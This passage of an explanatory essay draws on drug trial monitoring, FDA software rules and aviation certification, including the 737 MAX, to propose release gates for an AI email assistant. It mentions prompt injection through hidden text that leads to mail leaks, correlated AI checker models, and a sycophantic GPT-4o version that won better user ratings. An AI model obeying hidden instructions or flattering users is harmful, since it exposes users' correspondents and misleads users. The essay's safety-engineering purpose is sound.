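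Newer designs correct both faults. In the continual reassessment method, researchers use the results from every patient to fit a curve relating dose to the risk of harm, then give the next patient the dose whose predicted risk is closest to the target. The Bayesian optimal interval design is simpler to run. With a target of 20%, researchers raise the dose if at most 15.7% of patients treated at the current dose have had a dose-limiting effect, and lower it if 23.8% or more have. If one patient in six has had such an effect (16.7%), they treat more patients at the same dose, whereas under the 3+3 rule they would raise it. In simulations, both designs generally find the intended dose more often than the 3+3 rule does.

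The goal of these trials is also open to doubt, because the highest dose that patients can bear for a few weeks may be more than they need, especially with newer cancer drugs that they take for months. US regulators approved the lung cancer drug sotorasib in 2021 at 960 mg a day but required its maker to test 240 mg as well. Companies should likewise test whether an AI feature works as well with fewer powers. If users are equally happy when the assistant drafts mail and they press "send" themselves, the company has no reason to test how much more autonomy they would tolerate.

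Groups as small as those in a phase 1 trial would not work for the email assistant, because they reveal only common harms. If three beta users each made 30 tidy-up requests, there would be an 80% chance that none of them saw a wrong deletion at F2's rate of 1 in 400 requests. A staged release needs groups large enough to reveal harms at the rate the team hopes to detect.

### Committees that can recommend stopping

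Large drug trials often have an independent data monitoring committee, typically made up of doctors and a statistician with no financial stake in the result. The patients, their doctors and the sponsor's staff usually don't know who is receiving the drug. The committee can see each group's results during the trial, and recommends whether to continue, change or stop it.

In the 1980s, doctors gave encainide and flecainide to heart attack survivors to suppress irregular heartbeats, which raised their risk of sudden death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether this saved lives. In April 1989, the investigators stopped both drugs on the recommendation of the trial's monitoring committee. By the final count, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo. The trial continued with a third drug, which the investigators also stopped later.

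The drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, which was the measure doctors were using. They would have passed a gate based on that measure, much as the sycophantic version of GPT-4o scored better in OpenAI's user ratings. The committee could recommend stopping because it was counting deaths.

Committees that check a trial's results repeatedly have to allow for the higher chance of a false positive. If a useless drug is tested at five equally spaced points in a trial, and each test has a 5% chance of a false positive on its own, the chance that at least one wrongly shows an effect is about 14%. Trial designers therefore set stopping limits in advance and usually require very strong evidence to stop early for benefit. They often accept weaker evidence to stop for harm, because continuing a harmful trial is worse than ending a promising one.

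A committee normally only advises, and the sponsor decides. Sponsors rarely reject a recommendation to stop on safety grounds, because they would have to defend that decision to ethics boards, regulators and possibly a court. OpenAI's embedded assessors also lack the power to stop a release, but OpenAI would face far less outside pressure if it ignored them.

The email company could ask an outside committee of a suicide-prevention specialist, a security engineer and a statistician to review weekly figures on reported leaks, wrong deletions and complaints about replies during the beta and the first months after launch. The committee could recommend suspending a single power of the AI feature. The chief operating officer would still decide, but if she refused, she would report the refusal and her reasons to the board. Anyone on duty can use the off switch after one alarming event, but the committee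 could also notice a slow increase in problems that never sets off an alarm.

### Unresolved defects in medical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices as well as drugs, and many kinds of software count as devices. Its current guidance on the documents that companies should submit is FDA's *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023). It doesn't ask for software without defects. Instead, FDA asks for a list of every "unresolved anomaly", meaning a defect that the company has decided to leave in the product. For each one, the company gives:

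- a description of the defect
- how the company found it and, where possible, its root cause
- its effect on safety and effectiveness, including how people actually use the device
- the outcome of that evaluation
- the reason, based on risk, for not fixing it

Where appropriate, the company also tells users how to work around the defect. The submission must include the list at both the basic and enhanced levels of documentation. The enhanced level is for software whose failure could probably cause death or serious injury, and it adds detailed test reports.

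The email company's gate record does not meet this standard. Its entry for F6 includes a reason for leaving the finding open, but its entry for F5 includes only the error rates. The company may have a good reason to tolerate the extra errors in Spanish during the beta, such as the need to collect Spanish mail for testing, but nobody has written it down. Nobody has warned the Spanish-speaking users either, though a notice would take very little effort.

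FDA also asks companies to set their criteria for acceptable risk before they first evaluate the software's risks. A company that can't reduce a risk enough to meet those criteria may still argue that the benefits outweigh it. Medicine can allow this more easily than an email service can, because the patient who bears a drug's side effects usually also benefits from the drug, while F1 exposes people who wrote to a user and gain nothing from the assistant.

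FDA notes in the guidance that companies find it hard to estimate how often software will fail, and that unrealistically low estimates can lead them to choose the wrong safeguards. In some cases it suggests setting the probability of failure to 1 and concentrating on the consequences. The email company doesn't need to do this for F2, because it can measure the failure rate. The assumption suits F1 well, since an attacker chooses the message and can keep trying. If the designers assume that hidden text will sometimes fool the model, they have to make sure that a fooled model can't send anything.

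### Change plans for AI devices

A device maker normally has to send FDA a new submission before making a change that could significantly affect safety. Makers often want to retrain AI devices, so this would mean frequent submissions. In December 2022, Congress allowed an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that the plan describe the changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely effects. FDA reviews the plan with the device, and the maker can then introduce those changes without another submission.

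FDA staff explained the approach in a webinar on the previous version, FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025). Their hypothetical device analyses images in real time and highlights tissue that may be cancerous. Its plan lets the maker retrain the model for speed if its accuracy in finding cancer and in ruling it out stays above preset levels. A retrained model processes images 20% faster with equivalent accuracy, so the maker can release it. Changing the dose of the imaging drug used with the device needs a new submission because the plan doesn't mention it.

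FDA recommends including only a few specific changes that the maker can test. A plan for the email assistant might contain this one:

| Part of the plan | Entry |
|---|---|
| Planned change | Reword the hidden instructions so that the assistant asks before it deletes a thread with attachments |
| Method | Repeat all S1 and S2 tests against the launch limits, then release to 1% of users for a week |
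| Likely effects | Fewer serious deletions, but more questions, which users may learn to approve without reading |

The company should compare each new version with the one it originally approved. Suppose the fix for F2 has reduced wrong deletions to 1 in 10,000 requests, or 1,000 a week after the public launch. Ten small updates that each raised the rate by 10% would bring that to about 2,600 a week. Comparing each update with the previous version would almost certainly miss each increase, because detecting a 10% change in such a rare event takes millions of trials. FDA recommends comparing changed versions with the unmodified device. Under the U.S. Code, a maker that seeks clearance for a new device by comparing it with an older one must likewise use the older device's version from before any changes under the plan.

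FDA warned in its December 2024 guidance, since replaced, that a maker's departure from its plan would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded" (reproduced in Innolitics, *2024 FDA Guidance*, 2024). Selling such a device across state lines is illegal, and FDA can seek to seize it.

The email company can write a plan for its own changes but not for its supplier's, so a new model from the supplier still has to go through the release gate.

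### How aviation ties evidence to severity

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) classes each possible failure of an aircraft system by its effects and sets how rare it must be. The table combines the targets in the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B* with the software levels of DO-178C, an industry standard that the FAA accepts. An objective is a task that developers must complete and document, such as checking that every requirement has a test.

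| Failure class | Effect | Highest rate, per flight hour | Software level | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E | 0 |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
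| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion | A | 71 |

Nobody can establish a failure rate of one in a billion hours by testing. By the rule of three, that would take three billion hours without a failure, or 1,000 aircraft flying day and night for more than 340 years. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the known failure rates of parts. If a disaster requires three independent parts to fail in the same hour, and each fails once in 1,000 hours, the disaster's rate is one in a billion hours.

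Besides the calculation, the FAA requires that no single failure be catastrophic, however unlikely it is. It counts any set of failures as a single failure if the maker can't show they are independent. This is a good rule for AI safeguards. Suppose the email assistant obeys 1% of hidden instructions, and a second model that checks its actions misses 1% of bad ones. If the two are independent, 1 attack in 10,000 gets through. But if they are versions of the same model, and text that fools the first also fools the second half the time, 1 in 200 gets through, and under the FAA's definition the two would count as only one safeguard.

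Engineers can't calculate a failure rate for software in the same way, because a program fails when its design is wrong for the situation, rather than by wearing out. DO-178C therefore requires more thorough work as the possible harm increases. For level C, tests have to run every statement in the program. For level A, they also have to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Level A's extra rigour comes largely from independent checking. It has only nine more objectives than level C, but somebody other than the developer has to check 30 of its objectives, compared with five at level C.

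The email company can copy this cheaply. An engineer who fixes an S3 finding could test her own fix. For an S1 finding, someone else would write and run the tests, and an outside specialist would review the results.

Tests of program code don't carry over to language models. A single prompt runs almost every line of the code that computes a model's reply, because the model's behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers rather than written instructions. A test suite could therefore cover all the code and reveal almost nothing about what the model will do.

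The FAA's numerical limits wouldn't work here either. They become 100 times stricter with each class above Minor. If the company tightened its 3% limit for faulty summaries at S3 by the same factor, the limit would be 0.03% for S2 and 3 in a million for S1. Showing that S1 failures are rarer than that would take about a million trials without a failure. The company can't write a million different attacks, so for S1 harms it has to depend more on removing dangerous powers than on testing.

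### Open problem reports

Aircraft software can also enter service with known defects. The FAA's *Management of Open Problem Reports (OPRs)* (2022), which the agency lists as active, explains how makers can handle them. The advice isn't legally binding, but a maker needs the FAA's acceptance to use a different approach.

A problem report is open if it hasn't reached the state "closed" when the FAA approves the product. A report counts as "resolved" once engineers have fixed the problem and verified the fix. It becomes closed only after a formal review confirms that the fix works, so a repaired defect can still appear on the open list. The FAA asks makers to use at least four classes:

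| Class | What the report concerns | May it stay open at approval? |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | A problem that could lead to a major, hazardous or catastrophic failure, or break operating rules | Only if mitigation or another justification makes its safety effect acceptable |
| Functional | Another problem that affects what the product does | Yes, with its cause and any limits on use |
| Process | A departure from the development process that can't affect safety or function | Yes, with reasons |
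| Life cycle data | A fault in the documents alone | Yes, with reasons |

If a problem fits more than one class, the highest applies. The maker writes a summary of all open reports in language the affected companies can understand, and gives it to the FAA on request. The summary includes the conditions under which each problem occurs and any limits on using the product.

The rule for Significant problems resembles the email company's rule for S2 findings in a beta. Unlike the email company, though, the FAA lets a maker count another company's safeguard when grading a problem only after confirming with that company that the safeguard works. Under that rule, the email company would have to check with its supplier that the filter for hidden text is on and stays on before lowering a grade because of it.

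A parts supplier often doesn't know how an aircraft maker will use its part. If a problem could be Functional in one aircraft and Significant in another, the supplier must grade it Significant. Suppliers of language models should follow the same rule. A model that sometimes obeys instructions hidden in text is a nuisance in a tool that summarises public web pages, but dangerous in an assistant that can send private mail. The supplier can't know which product a customer is building, so it should report the weakness at the higher grade and let the customer lower it.

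Makers also have to assess how open problems are related, which the email company hasn't done. Its beta limits the harm from F2 by sending users a weekly list of deleted threads. If the assistant writes a one-line summary of each thread for that list, F4 could reverse a summary's meaning, and the user might not realise the thread was worth restoring. Each finding would look acceptable alone, but F4 would have disabled the safeguard for F2.

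### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA approved the first Boeing 737 MAX on March 8, 2017. A Lion Air flight crashed in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both cases, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

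In both crashes, one bad sensor therefore led to disaster, even though the rules don't allow any single failure to be catastrophic. According to Indonesia's final report on the Lion Air crash, the design passed because Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. That assumption made the failure seem less severe, so relying on a single sensor met the requirements.

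Boeing had evidence against this assumption. Federal guidelines allowed pilots four seconds to respond, but one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten in a simulated MCAS failure and judged the result "catastrophic". The committee found that Boeing kept this result from the FAA, according to ASIS International. Good Morning America quotes the committee's conclusion that Boeing also failed to classify MCAS as safety-critical, which reduced the attention the software received.

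The email company makes similar assumptions about its users. F2 is acceptable in the beta only if users read the weekly list, and F4 qualifies as S3 only if they check the source sentence beside a summary. The company should test both assumptions. It could delete unimportant threads from the accounts of users who have agreed to such tests and count how many they restore.

Boeing also made MCAS more powerful during development, increasing how far it could move the tail surface at a time from 0.6 degrees to 2.5 degrees. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that key FAA certification engineers had not known about the change. A system that gains new power should be reviewed again, but this can happen only if the reviewers are told about the change.

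#### Approval by the maker's own employees

Under a programme that Congress required, the FAA delegated part of its certification work to manufacturers, so some Boeing employees checked Boeing's aircraft on the FAA's behalf. Delegation is practical because the FAA doesn't have enough engineers to examine every part, and the people who designed a system understand it best. But these employees depended on Boeing for their careers while the company was racing to compete with Airbus. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists this conflict of interest among the House committee report's five main factors, along with production pressure, faulty assumptions, concealment and Boeing's influence over the FAA. The FAA also sometimes overruled its own technical experts, according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In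 737 Max Debacle*.

The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report in an angry tone, but its main facts don't depend on a party's view. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. The committee answered that if two planes of a compliant design could crash within five months of each other, the regulations were flawed. The committee's argument is stronger, because a gate that works as written and still approves a dangerous product needs different criteria, not just better compliance.

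After the first crash, the FAA tolerated a known defect in service. It told airlines to remind pilots how to respond, and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. An FAA analysis in December 2018 estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The second crash came three months later. Averaging the risk over several decades made the danger seem distant, but the estimate did not rule out a crash in the first few months. The email company would make the same mistake if it left a leak unfixed after launch because it expected only a few cases a year.

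#### What the law changed

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The FAA still delegates work to manufacturers' employees, but it now approves each employee who acts for it, and supervisors at the manufacturer can face penalties for interfering with their work. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about systems that can move an aircraft's controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must review a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates certain work on critical new designs. The FAA cites the Act in its revised guidance on system safety, which calls for clear documentation of failure modes and pilots' response times.

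These rules fit AI companies well because they address concealment and pressure, which don't depend on the technology. The email company could protect its testers in the same way. A manager who pressed a tester to lower a grade would have to answer to the board, and the product manager would have to list every power added since the last review, even those that seemed minor.

### Where the comparison with AI features fails

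Aviation's calculations depend on parts behaving consistently over time. A manufacturer can look up how often a type of sensor has failed over millions of flight hours. The email company has no such record for its model, and by the time it had collected one, the supplier might have retired that version. Results from a few hundred test prompts are weaker evidence than a service history, even when they are reported as a precise percentage.

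The failure targets also leave out deliberate attacks. The FAA's definition of an external event covers gusts, lightning and bird strikes but excludes sabotage, which aviation handles through separate security rules. This makes sense because attackers, unlike birds, look for an engine's weak points. F1 consists entirely of deliberate attacks, so calling the leak "extremely improbable" in the aviation sense would be meaningless, since the rate would hold only until somebody found a better attack.

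Products in both industries also change slowly. Regulators approved Boeing's first 737 in 1967, and the MAX was its twelfth derivative. A drug keeps the same molecule after approval. Regulators can therefore spend months on one decision and rely on it for years, although each new 737 could inherit outdated assumptions from an older one. A year-long review would be little use for an AI model that suppliers replace within 18 months. The email company needs tests that it can repeat in days, and has to accept that they will be less thorough.

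The largest difference between these fields and AI features is legal. The FDA can keep a drug off the market, and the FAA can ground a fleet, as it did with the 737 MAX on March 13, 2019, after many other countries had acted. An ordinary email assistant normally needs no regulator's approval before launch, so the company that hopes to profit from it also decides whether it is safe enough. The company can give up some of that freedom by contract. For example, it could let business customers leave without penalty if it launches with an open S1 finding, and promise them the full list of open findings before they sign.
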